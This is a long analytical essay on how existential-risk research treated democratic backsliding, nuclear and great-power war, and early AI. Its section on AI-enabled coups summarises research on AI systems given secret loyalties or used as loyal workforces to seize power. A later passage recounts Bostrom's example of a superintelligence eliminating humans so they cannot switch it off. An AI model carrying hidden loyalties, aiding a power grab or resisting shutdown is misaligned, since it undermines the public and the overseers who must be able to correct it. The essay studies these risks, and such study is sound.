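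Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. The regimes became less repressive when new leaders took over who were unwilling to keep inflicting such suffering, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from abroad and falls behind rivals that may one day overthrow it. Totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between openness, which may produce successors who doubt the system, and isolation, which leads to slow decline. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because there would be no other countries for its leaders to envy or fall behind.

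Caplan thought better surveillance would add little to the danger, since the old regimes were already good at frightening ordinary dissidents. But they couldn't find the sceptics inside the party, and he feared that brain scans or genetic screening might. If medicine kept a dictator alive indefinitely, there would also be no succession. He warned, in the chapter and again on Econlib (2008), that people frightened of other catastrophes might set up a world government to prevent them and end up with something worse.

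Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. If the number of countries fell to one, he would raise that to 25 per cent, and if the number didn't fall at all, he would lower it to 0.1 per cent. These figures imply a limit on how likely he thought a world government was. Let *w* be the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and give every other case his lowest figure:

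0.25*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*) = 0.05,

which makes *w* about 0.2. The cases in between presumably carry more risk than 0.1 per cent, so his numbers allow at most a one in five chance of a single world state in a thousand years. Spread evenly, his 5 per cent comes to about half a percentage point per century, and he expected little of it soon.

Caplan also argued that we shouldn't take social disasters less seriously than asteroids just because social science is imprecise. Cremer and Kemp made a related criticism of existential-risk research thirteen years later.

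But Caplan's chapter has very little on how democracies fail. Ordinary authoritarianism gets two footnotes, in which he calls it quite durable and arguably still the most common form of government. He wrote that such regimes can tolerate contact with freer countries because many of them keep their people reasonably prosperous. By his argument, a mild autocracy can survive without a world government. Existential-risk researchers cared most about permanent outcomes, so they had reason to study this durable kind of tyranny more closely. Caplan also expected any world government to begin as a democracy and perhaps decay later. His main scenario therefore depends on democratic backsliding, but he didn't explain how that would happen.

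Other writers in the field also thought on a global scale. *Singleton*, a forum post, argues that a world government would help against most existential risks, but that a stable world tyranny would itself be an existential risk.

### Money and research after 2016

In September 2016, before the American presidential election, the field's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, announced $20 million in gifts to groups trying to defeat Donald Trump and elect Democrats. They said they had never endorsed a candidate before and had reservations about large donors influencing elections. Their main complaint was that Trump offered a zero-sum politics in which one group gains only if others lose.

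The couple spent more on that one election than their foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given the field's best-known institute, at Oxford, by December 2021. Cremer and Kemp put the institute's total at a little over $14 million. But the couple's election gifts were personal and political, and they didn't start a research programme on how weaker democracy affects the risk of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also totalled the foundation's grants by cause and found $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. They said their list was incomplete, so it can't show that the foundation gave nothing for democratic institutions.

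Researchers mostly stayed with Caplan's question. In *The Precipice*, Ord described three kinds of permanent dystopia: one that a small group forces on everybody, one that nobody wants but nobody can escape, and one that most people want by mistake. His models for the first were Hitler, Stalin and Orwell's *1984*. An elected government that weakens its courts over ten years isn't on the list, although Ord's idea of risk factors could include it.

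The short entry on liberal democracy in 80,000 Hours' 2020 list of further problems came closer. It said that shifts towards authoritarianism might be risk factors for disasters such as great-power war, but that many political scientists and officials already worked on the problem and 80,000 Hours wasn't sure how to improve on their efforts. This is the neglectedness defence, given at the time by somebody in the field about this subject. But it came four years after the 2016 election, so it can't explain what researchers were thinking in 2010.

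The same year, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote a long forum essay on how to keep sadistic or psychopathic people out of power, a more practical question than how a world state might endure. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a later and fuller profile by 80,000 Hours, includes their essay in its reading list. The profile describes a permanent totalitarian regime as not particularly likely, because such a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. It also repeats Caplan's warning that institutions built to control dangerous technology could centralise power. At Cambridge, Beard and colleagues named poor governance among the ways people create global risks for themselves, but none of the ten chapters of their 2023 book is about democracy.

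### How far democracy has declined

The two best-known measures of democracy both show a long decline. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. A country scores well if it has free, fair and openly contested elections, equal civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive. V-Dem calls any substantial loss of these qualities *autocratisation*. The term covers coups and dictatorships that become harsher, as well as the erosion of democracy by elected leaders, which is the subject of this section.

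On these definitions, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were autocratising in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. It counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, where 74 per cent of the world's people live. How far the average level of democracy has fallen depends on how countries are weighted.

| Weight given to each country | Peak of the index | Fall by 2025 | Level last seen |
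|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10 per cent | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30 per cent | 1978 |
| By economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36 per cent | More than 50 years ago |

Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties and classes them as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that scores fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35. The share of people who live in Free countries has dropped from 46 to 21 per cent in two decades. Yet the number of Free countries has hardly changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88 in 2025, and 76 of the original 87 have stayed Free throughout. *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hard* (2026), also from Freedom House, reports that media freedom, personal expression and due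 process have fallen most among the 25 indicators it tracks.

India accounts for much of the gap between the figures that count people and those that count countries. It has about 18 per cent of the world's population, V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy, and Freedom House has lowered it to Partly Free. Without India's reclassification, V-Dem's 74 per cent would be about 56, against 50 per cent in 2005. The headline figures therefore reflect a severe decline in a few very large countries more than a collapse of democracy everywhere. The United States is now one of those countries. Nord and colleagues estimate that its democracy has fallen to its 1965 level, and they no longer class it as a liberal democracy.

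The decline also looks different from the one Caplan feared. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, observes that autocratisation is now much slower and typically less violent than in the twentieth century.

### The dispute over the measurements

Some political scientists doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng point out that both indices depend on expert opinion. V-Dem usually has five to ten experts answer each question about a country, for example by rating an election from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 4 (free and fair apart from minor errors). Its statistical model corrects for experts who are always harsh or always lenient, but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over the years. Experts who keep reading that democracy is dying may start to judge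 the same facts more severely.

Little and Meng collected facts that take little judgment to establish, mostly up to about 2020. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s. The winners' share of the vote had, if anything, shrunk, and leaders weren't evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer had been killed for their work. Leaders weren't staying in power longer, though you would expect them to if leaders everywhere were dismantling democracy.

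V-Dem's equal-weight average has fallen by about 0.04, which is 0.16 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Drift in the experts' standards would produce that decline if about one expert in six marked everything a point lower than in 2012. The population-weighted average has fallen by about 0.12, which would require nearly half the experts to do the same. These figures are only a rough guide, because V-Dem's index isn't a simple average of the answers. Drift could plausibly account for most of the equal-weight decline. It could account for the population-weighted decline only if it was very large or if experts became harsher mainly about big countries that are often in the news.

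V-Dem's defenders replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) and elsewhere that supposedly objective measures also involve judgment, and that experts who revise their scores don't become more pessimistic. Little and Meng accept such results in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, but say that none of them tests whether everyone's standards changed at once. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) uses observable facts to predict what the indices should show, and finds at most a modest decline that began later than some indices suggest. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* calls the early claims of global decline overstated, but accepts that Hungary, India and Poland backslid.

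Little and Meng quote a 2020 article that called the drop in the scores minuscule and within V-Dem's margin of error. On its latest data, however, V-Dem reports that the fall in its equal-weight average has been statistically significant since 2020. A significance test still can't detect a bias that all the experts share. The doubters' side has a weakness too, because an index built on election results would miss the recent change in the United States. V-Dem finds that the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third there in 2025, while the quality of elections hardly changed.

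There is strong evidence of serious backsliding in several large countries but only weak evidence of a general trend. The large countries matter more for existential risk because they have most of the nuclear weapons and the leading AI companies. V-Dem's output-weighted average comes closest of the three to measuring backsliding in these countries, but it exaggerates the erosion. China's share of the world economy has risen by about 13 percentage points since 2000. Moving that much weight to a country with a score near zero would lower the average by about 0.08, roughly a third of the fall, even if no democracy had changed.

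### What backsliding might do to existential risk

A leader with fewer checks on him can take bigger gambles. Caplan notes in his chapter that Hitler's generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy but didn't stop him. This argument works better for slow decisions, such as starting a secret weapons programme, than for the most dangerous fast decision, ordering a nuclear strike. An American president can already do that without asking Congress or the courts, so there is little restraint left to lose.

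Democratic backsliding may also slow warnings of disaster. Caplan observed that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report looming disasters because a warning sounds like dissent. He also observed that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of the coming German invasion. Milder versions occur in democracies. In 2020, political appointees in the American health department pressed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to change its reports on COVID-19. A warning about an engineered virus would have to come through the same agency.

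Democratic backsliding may also weaken international agreements. A president can leave a treaty, or quietly break it, more easily when the legislature, courts and press are weak. But democratic checks can also stop treaties from taking effect. The United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when American democracy was much stronger by V-Dem's measure than it is now.

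Some autocracies do act on long-term threats. Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. His example was how fast Stalin built nuclear weapons. China's response to COVID-19 fits both parts of his claim. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning his colleagues, and less than three weeks later the government locked down the city of 11 million. China has also installed far more solar power than any democracy.

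This is a good argument against assuming that every autocracy is reckless. It is less reassuring about backsliding, because China's capacity to plan comes from decades of building a disciplined party and bureaucracy. An elected leader who fills the civil service with loyalists may get an autocracy's secrecy without China's competence.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, is the field's most direct work on threats to democracy. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They consider the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself and much more neglected. They think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects.

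Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and that the fear they will refuse restrains rulers. AI that outperforms experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack could remove that restraint. The paper's summary gives three reasons. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could get exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

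Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote in the 2008 book that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a lead for long enough. Davidson and his colleagues mostly consider a single country, where a shorter lead might be enough. The loyal AI workforce they describe would also reduce the problem Caplan thought decisive, since a ruler who can replace officials with software has fewer closet sceptics to worry about.

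This work does treat ordinary backsliding as one route to a seizure of power. In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. According to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, AI-driven backsliding could also differ significantly from earlier cases. But the main concern is still the seizure of power itself. A government that packs its courts without AI matters here mainly because it would leave fewer people able to stop a later coup.

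MacAskill and Assadi's 2026 argument about lock-in, also from Forethought, is a reason to treat ordinary backsliding as more important. But their paper is about how to set priorities, not how democracies erode or recover.

### How the case stands

The general trend of democratic backsliding was hard to foresee, and scholars still disagree about whether there is one. It was easier to foresee that elected leaders could use their office to concentrate power. Chávez had been doing this for nearly a decade by 2008, so an example of democracy failing without a coup was easy to find. Political scientists had also written about such leaders well before existential-risk researchers did.

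*Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter by Caplan on totalitarianism, so it plainly treated political disaster as part of its subject. Bostrom's narrower 2002 definition of existential risk covered only lasting tyranny. Researchers took up ordinary democratic backsliding late, but they examined the extreme kind early and quite well. This pattern supports the critics' claim that the field's definitions exclude lesser harms. It counts against the idea that researchers in the field couldn't think about politics, since Caplan, Ord, and Althaus and Baumann all did.

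Whether democratic backsliding has changed existential risk depends heavily on the United States. The effect may be small if US institutions recover before AI becomes powerful enough to entrench whoever is in office. If they don't, existential-risk researchers will have studied permanent tyranny for most of two decades while neglecting the most likely way for it to begin.

Earlier research would probably not have changed any election. Moskovitz and Tuna's $20 million went to the losing side, and the field had no special knowledge of how to win votes. But it had an unusual combination of contacts in AI laboratories and an interest in studying tyranny. Bostrom had raised the idea of seizing power through an AI breakthrough by 2006, and only three people wrote the 2025 report on coups. If somebody had written it ten years earlier, when OpenAI was just starting, the people drafting OpenAI's rules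 might have considered who the systems would obey.

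## Great-power and nuclear war before 2022

Critics say that existential-risk researchers gave too little weight to war between great powers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia and the United States have not fought a direct war since then, and Russia has used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Researchers may still have missed that a great-power war was becoming more likely, or that hostility between great powers would make other dangers worse. Their publications, their probability estimates and the field's funding are evidence on both points.

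### Publications

Nuclear war was a standard subject of existential-risk research from the beginning. In 2002, Bostrom ranked it second among the sudden ways humanity could go extinct. Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book has two chapters by outside specialists, one on nuclear war by the arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione and one on nuclear terrorism by Gary Ackerman and William Potter. In the foreword, Rees warned that the threat of global nuclear catastrophe might be only "in temporary abeyance". The twentieth century had seen two world wars and the rise and fall of the Soviet Union, and he thought the next hundred years could bring equally drastic changes and a nuclear stand-off between new superpowers. He also saw a growing risk that a few nuclear weapons would be used in a local conflict.

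Later work was more technical. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, modelled how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In 2018 it published a model of the ways a nuclear war could start, with a list of 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities wrote a series of studies on which nuclear wars would do most harm, how much of each arsenal would survive a first strike, how many people would die and how likely such a war was. She expected the explosions in a war between the United States and Russia to kill 30 to 75 million people, not counting deaths from any famine that followed.

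Existential-risk researchers still discussed nuclear war in 2020, when AI had become the field's main concern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that March, Ord spent about twelve minutes on nuclear war and ten on AI.

The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that researchers ignored nuclear war. They have a better case on conventional war between large states, which the 2008 book's editors admitted deserved a chapter it didn't get. Most of this literature starts with the missile launch, or the crisis just before it, and contains little about why great powers become hostile.

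### What odds researchers gave

The best early record of the field's opinions is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They asked people at the Oxford institute's conference in July 2008 to guess how likely various disasters were before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
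| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since participants gave nanotechnology weapons a higher chance of causing extinction than all wars combined, even though people would most likely use such weapons in a war.

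Still, these people thought war was three times as likely as any other listed cause to kill a billion people. They ranked it lower because they believed somebody would survive. Judging by the medians, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would have about a one in ten chance of killing everyone, whereas an AI that killed a billion would kill everyone.

The choice of what to count can therefore reverse the order. Suppose we count only people alive in 2008, about 6.7 billion, and assume that any disaster in the middle column that stops short of extinction kills exactly a billion. The expected deaths are

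wars: 0.26 × 1 billion + 0.04 × 6.7 billion ≈ 530 million;

AI: 0.05 × 6.7 billion ≈ 335 million.

War comes first by a wide margin. If extinction is nearly all that matters, AI comes first, by 5 per cent to 4. (Medians from different questions don't strictly combine like this, so the sum is only an illustration.)

By 2020 the gap had widened. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 1,000 from nuclear war (a figure that NTI's *Risky Business* also reports), about one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in ten from AI. He treated great-power war separately, as a risk factor that might add a percentage point or more to total existential risk, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war. His estimate was higher because a great-power war could also lead to new weapons and reckless development of technology.

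In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord quotes his earlier view that a war between great powers in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable". He had added that a century is a long time and that international tension might again be growing. No such war has happened so far, but Ord says the situation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine was markedly worse than anyone had anticipated when he first wrote.

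All these numbers are weak. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. In one, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four steps, beginning with the events that lead to a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Hellman said he chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". Beard and colleagues found that existential-risk researchers often repeat figures from poor applications of such methods even when better estimates exist. A ranking that puts the risk from AI a hundred times above the risk from nuclear war therefore depends mostly on the reasons behind it, mainly the argument about survivors.

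### Why survivors counted for so much

Bostrom told Alex, a writer profiling him for the Soho House club's magazine in 2014, that a nuclear war would have caused mass starvation. But according to the models of 2014, he said, "there would have been pockets of survivors in temperate regions", who might have repopulated the Earth. He apparently meant a war that could have happened in the past, when arsenals were much larger.

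Nuclear winter models begin with burning cities. If smoke rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and it may block sunlight for five to ten years. In 2019, a team led from Rutgers University modelled an all-out war between the United States and Russia. According to Rutgers' *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth*, much of the land in the Northern Hemisphere would be below freezing in summer, and some areas would lose almost 90 per cent of their growing season. Alan Robock, a climate scientist on the team, said that famine would threaten nearly all of the world's 7.7 billion people.

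The severity of a nuclear winter depends on the amount of smoke, which depends on the targets. Most missile silos stand among fields and grassland, which produce far less smoke than cities when they burn. Rodriguez thought each side would aim mainly at the other's weapons, and estimated about 31 million tonnes of smoke, with a 90 per cent range from 14 to 68 million. She gave an 11 per cent chance of passing 50 million tonnes, the level at which the studies she used predict a severe nuclear winter. In her first version she had put that chance at less than 1 per cent, but she raised it after readers' comments led her to correct three formulas and to allow for several bombs on each big city.

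Rodriguez thought a famine on this scale would kill between 36 and 96 per cent of humanity. Even at the upper end, about 300 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in the year 1000.

The real toll could be much lower, because scientists disagree about how much a modern city would burn. Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory says the big question is how much fuel there is (Derouin, 2019, *Nuclear winter may bring a decade of destruction*). He still expects a nuclear war's direct effects to be significant. If he is right to doubt the worst climate forecasts, extinction is even less likely.

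Ord's version of the argument in *The Precipice* relied on New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, which are unlikely targets and would be protected by the sea from the worst of the cold. He found it hard to see why they wouldn't survive with most of their technology and institutions intact. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a forum post that began as notes from May 2020, questions this and also expresses less confidence about recovery from collapse in general. Other effective altruists pointed out that New Zealand imports all its refined fuel. After a nuclear war it would probably lose that supply, and without diesel and imported fertiliser its farms would grow much less food. One reply was that the country could run its tractors and food lorries on a fairly small amount of biofuel, if it planned ahead.

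So extinction by nuclear winter looks unlikely, and *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another forum post, argues that the chance of direct extinction is far below even Ord's figure. But the field's definition of existential catastrophe also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny. A country that survived the winter might still face armed neighbours who were short of food, governments with emergency powers, and the remaining warheads. One reply to the post argued that asking whether today's arsenals could kill everyone misses most of the danger, because a nuclear war could make other causes of extinction or permanent tyranny more likely.

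Nobody has measured these indirect effects, and a world that was rebuilding might also develop dangerous technology more slowly. But the survival argument leaves them out. It is a good reason to rank nuclear winter below AI as an extinction risk, and a much weaker reason to give little attention to what great powers would do to each other before and after a war.

### Money

Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor, clearly preferred other causes to nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp counted $37 million in its grants for global catastrophic risks. Even if all of that had gone to nuclear war, which is very unlikely, AI would have received more than five times as much ($196 million) and biosecurity more than twice as much.

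However, nuclear work had other donors. MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* puts the foundation's nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020 at just over $100 million, or about $17 million a year. According to Ord, this was about 45 per cent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. If that share held throughout, total funding for those six years was around $220 million, a little more than Open Philanthropy had given for AI. A donor looking for neglected problems in 2019 could reasonably have left nuclear work to MacArthur.

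At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to end what it called its "big bet" on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons. The bet was badly timed, since President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and an outside evaluation found no clear path from the programme's work to its long-term aims. The foundation then spent roughly another $30 million on 52 closing grants, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. Evaluators later told the foundation that it had ended the programme "at a sensitive moment".

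The withdrawal should have changed how other donors valued additional funding. Under the simple model of neglectedness, a 45 per cent drop in total funding makes the next dollar about 1.8 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.55). Donors learned of the decision in early 2021, a year before the invasion.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors sympathetic to effective altruism, responded by funding nuclear work and later opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy. But in June 2022, Toma (2022) estimated that even with newcomers such as Longview, MacArthur's exit would leave a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. She also thought filling the gap would not be enough, because nuclear security was already highly neglected.

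### Rising attention before the invasion

Some people in effective altruism were already trying to raise the priority of great-power war. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, presented at the movement's 2018 London conference, Tse (2018) considered preventing great-power wars as a possible cause for donors. He argued that such wars would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely and speed up work on other unsafe technology. In *Risks from great power competition*, Nedal told another effective altruism audience that arms control agreements might be unravelling. He also warned that great powers tend to fight indirectly, through smaller countries, and gave Syria as his example. Indirect conflict of this kind is much closer to what happened in Ukraine than a surprise missile launch is.

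The fullest study came in 2021, from Stephen Clare at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving. He had no academic training in international relations, so he read several long reviews of the research and interviewed about 20 experts. His *Great power conflict report* covers the causes of war, how competition between great powers could lead to a global catastrophe, and specific organisations donors could fund. Clare wrote that outcomes ranging from all-out war to renewed cooperation were possible, and that donors could help influence which one occurred.

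In a follow-up in early February 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35 per cent, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent. Spread evenly, 35 per cent comes to between 5 and 6 per cent a decade, whereas Ord had called war in the 2020s almost unthinkable.

Much of Clare's concern came from the statistics of past wars. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity, so a war would have to be more than 30 times as bad to kill everyone. If deaths in war follow a power law, as Hanson assumed in the 2008 book, a war that large can't be ruled out. Clare put the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. In a later discussion of the forum post *Can a war cause human extinction*, a commenter, apparently Clare, accepted that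 his estimates were very likely too high, since other models of the same data imply much lower chances.

Clare's work shows that someone in the field took great-power war seriously six months before the invasion. But this was late for a field almost 20 years old, and he still described the subject as understudied.

### Forecasts after the invasion

Within two weeks of the invasion, effective altruists were asking whether to leave London. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a strong record in online tournaments, gathered estimates from eight people, five of them members, between 6 and 10 March. They split the question into four steps and multiplied the probabilities. They dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and combined the rest by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean and converting the result back to a probability. This gives a single high estimate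 less influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean of odds gives about 1 per cent.

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist who had worked on the approval of the New START treaty for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, then estimated the same steps. Scoblic gave his figures reluctantly, to show where the disagreement lay:

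| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| Nuclear strike on London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Well-informed residents can't get out first | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people in central London killed | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death in the next month from staying | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

The forecasters estimated a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours, so they didn't recommend leaving.

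Scoblic's result is about 15 times higher than the forecasters', mostly because he differed on what would happen after the first nuclear explosion. The forecasters thought leaders would have chances to pull back at every stage. He answered that strategists had argued about this since the start of the Cold War without settling it. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and in 2018 the head of America's nuclear forces said a big annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

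Two of the forecasters replied that uncertainty doesn't mean 50 per cent. They argued that if a nuclear exchange could develop in four ways and only one destroys London, someone who knows nothing should put the chance at 25 per cent. Scoblic pointed out that this answer depends on how you count the possibilities, so anyone can lower the estimated risk to London by listing more kinds of contained war. He is right, but the same problem affects his own starting point of 50 per cent.

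The forecasters also said that two corrections would close most of the gap. The first was that their readers would leave London early, as some had reacted early to COVID-19. The second was that they had a better average of the estimates Rodriguez had collected in 2019, which lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia from 0.38 to 0.13 per cent. The first correction is reasonable. The second has less effect than they claimed, because Scoblic's final calculation didn't start from Rodriguez's figure. Instead, he multiplied a 5 per cent chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year by a 25 per cent chance that it would turn nuclear.

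He thought expressing nuclear war as lost hours of productivity made it sound trivial, and that officials might take a low percentage as permission to ignore the danger.

In October 2022, as Russian forces retreated, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 per cent. Individual answers ran from 0.5 to 42 per cent. The group gave a 1.6 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would also spread beyond Ukraine. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that was the likelier outcome even at 16 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the figure was too high. The October post also misreported Scoblic's 5 per cent as the chance of a *nuclear* exchange within a *month*, which is about 50 times the chance he had given.

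Existential-risk researchers quickly asked what the war meant for themselves, published their reasoning, and publicly corrected some of their mistakes. But their forecasts of the risk to Londoners over one month covered only a small part of the subject. They couldn't show how years of hostility between nuclear powers would affect arms control or technology.

### Nuclear risk in late 2026

Ord concluded in early 2024 that nuclear risk had risen, because of the war, the loss of funding and the approaching end of New START. That treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It could be extended only once, which the two governments did in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now limits their long-range nuclear forces. Unlike Russia, the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, so it could add warheads to them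 without building new missiles. China has also been enlarging its arsenal.

Larger arsenals weaken the argument about survivors. Ord says one reason he didn't rate nuclear war higher in 2020 was that scientists knew of no way a war with the arsenals of the time could cause human extinction. But the argument probably weakens gradually as arsenals grow, because attackers who wanted to destroy cities would target the biggest ones first, so each additional warhead would produce less smoke than the one before.

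Nuclear-armed states have also fought elsewhere. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. The next month, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Neither was a war between today's strongest states, but the fighting between India and Pakistan was the kind of local conflict Rees had worried about in 2008.

MacArthur had finished winding down its programme by 2024, so nuclear groups now depend more on newer donors such as Longview. Toma estimated a $5 million funding gap before FTX collapsed. The collapse removed another possible source of money, so the real shortfall may well have been larger. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, published after the invasion, is a full profile of the subject and says that a modern great-power war would probably be the most destructive event in history.

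### Whether the low ranking was a mistake

Whether the invasion was foreseeable is a question for specialists on Russia. The wider deterioration in great-power relations was foreseeable in outline, because Nedal and Clare described much of it before February 2022. It was also within the field's scope, since great-power war was Ord's main example of a risk factor.

It is harder to say how much existential risk changed. On Ord's figures, doubling the direct risk from nuclear war would add 0.1 percentage points. If hostility raised the contribution of great-power war by a quarter, from 1 percentage point to 1.25, that would add 0.25 points. Hostility's effect on other dangers, such as a race to build advanced AI, therefore probably matters more than its effect on the direct risk from nuclear war. Clare left the effects of international tension out of his model because he was too unsure of them.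 Tension makes cooperation harder and encourages new weapons, but it may also encourage better defences, and rival countries are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Researchers seem to have ranked nuclear war low deliberately, for a reason they gave at the time and that still mostly holds. The label "foreseen but discounted" fits great-power war better, because Ord rated its contribution to existential risk highly, yet the field did little research on it.

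More research would not have stopped the invasion, but money might have helped arms control, because Ord credits the kind of work MacArthur funded with helping to persuade the American government to create New START. Filling the gap Toma identified would have cost about a fortieth of Open Philanthropy's total AI giving through 2021 each year, and it would have kept experienced people working on the treaty's replacement while there was still time to negotiate one.

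## The arrival of advanced AI as a chatbot

Critics say that existential-risk researchers, despite their attention to AI, had prepared for a different kind of system from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a *large language model*, an AI system that learns to predict text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that holds conversations.

### What researchers expected

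In *Superintelligence* (2014), the field's most influential book on AI, Bostrom sorted future systems into four types. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own, possibly pursuing very long-range objectives. A *tool* is more like ordinary software, with no goals of its own. If you wanted a cure for a disease, an oracle would describe one, a genie would make it and stop, and a sovereign might go on to reorganise medicine. A tool would search through possible drugs much as a route planner searches through roads.

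The types differ more in how people would control them than in what they could do. According to *Superintelligence 15*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought each type could more or less imitate the others. The notes arrange the types by how strongly a system pursues goals and how much control people keep over its actions. On that scheme, an AI that did an ordinary office job unsupervised would already count as a sovereign. Bostrom didn't think tools were clearly safe. According to SuperSummary, a study guide, this was because a tool's powerful internal search could discover dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour.

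Nick Bostrom's standard example of the danger was an agent with a fixed goal. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he described a superintelligence whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate humans so that they couldn't switch it off, then use their atoms to make more paperclips. He thought a big part of the challenge was finding a truly beneficial final goal and giving it to the first superintelligence.

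The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who spent his career getting machines to process language, complained in *Danger Ahead with AI* (2019) that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without examining its methods in detail. That is a reasonable complaint about Bostrom's book, but a closer study of the methods of 2014 would not have revealed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

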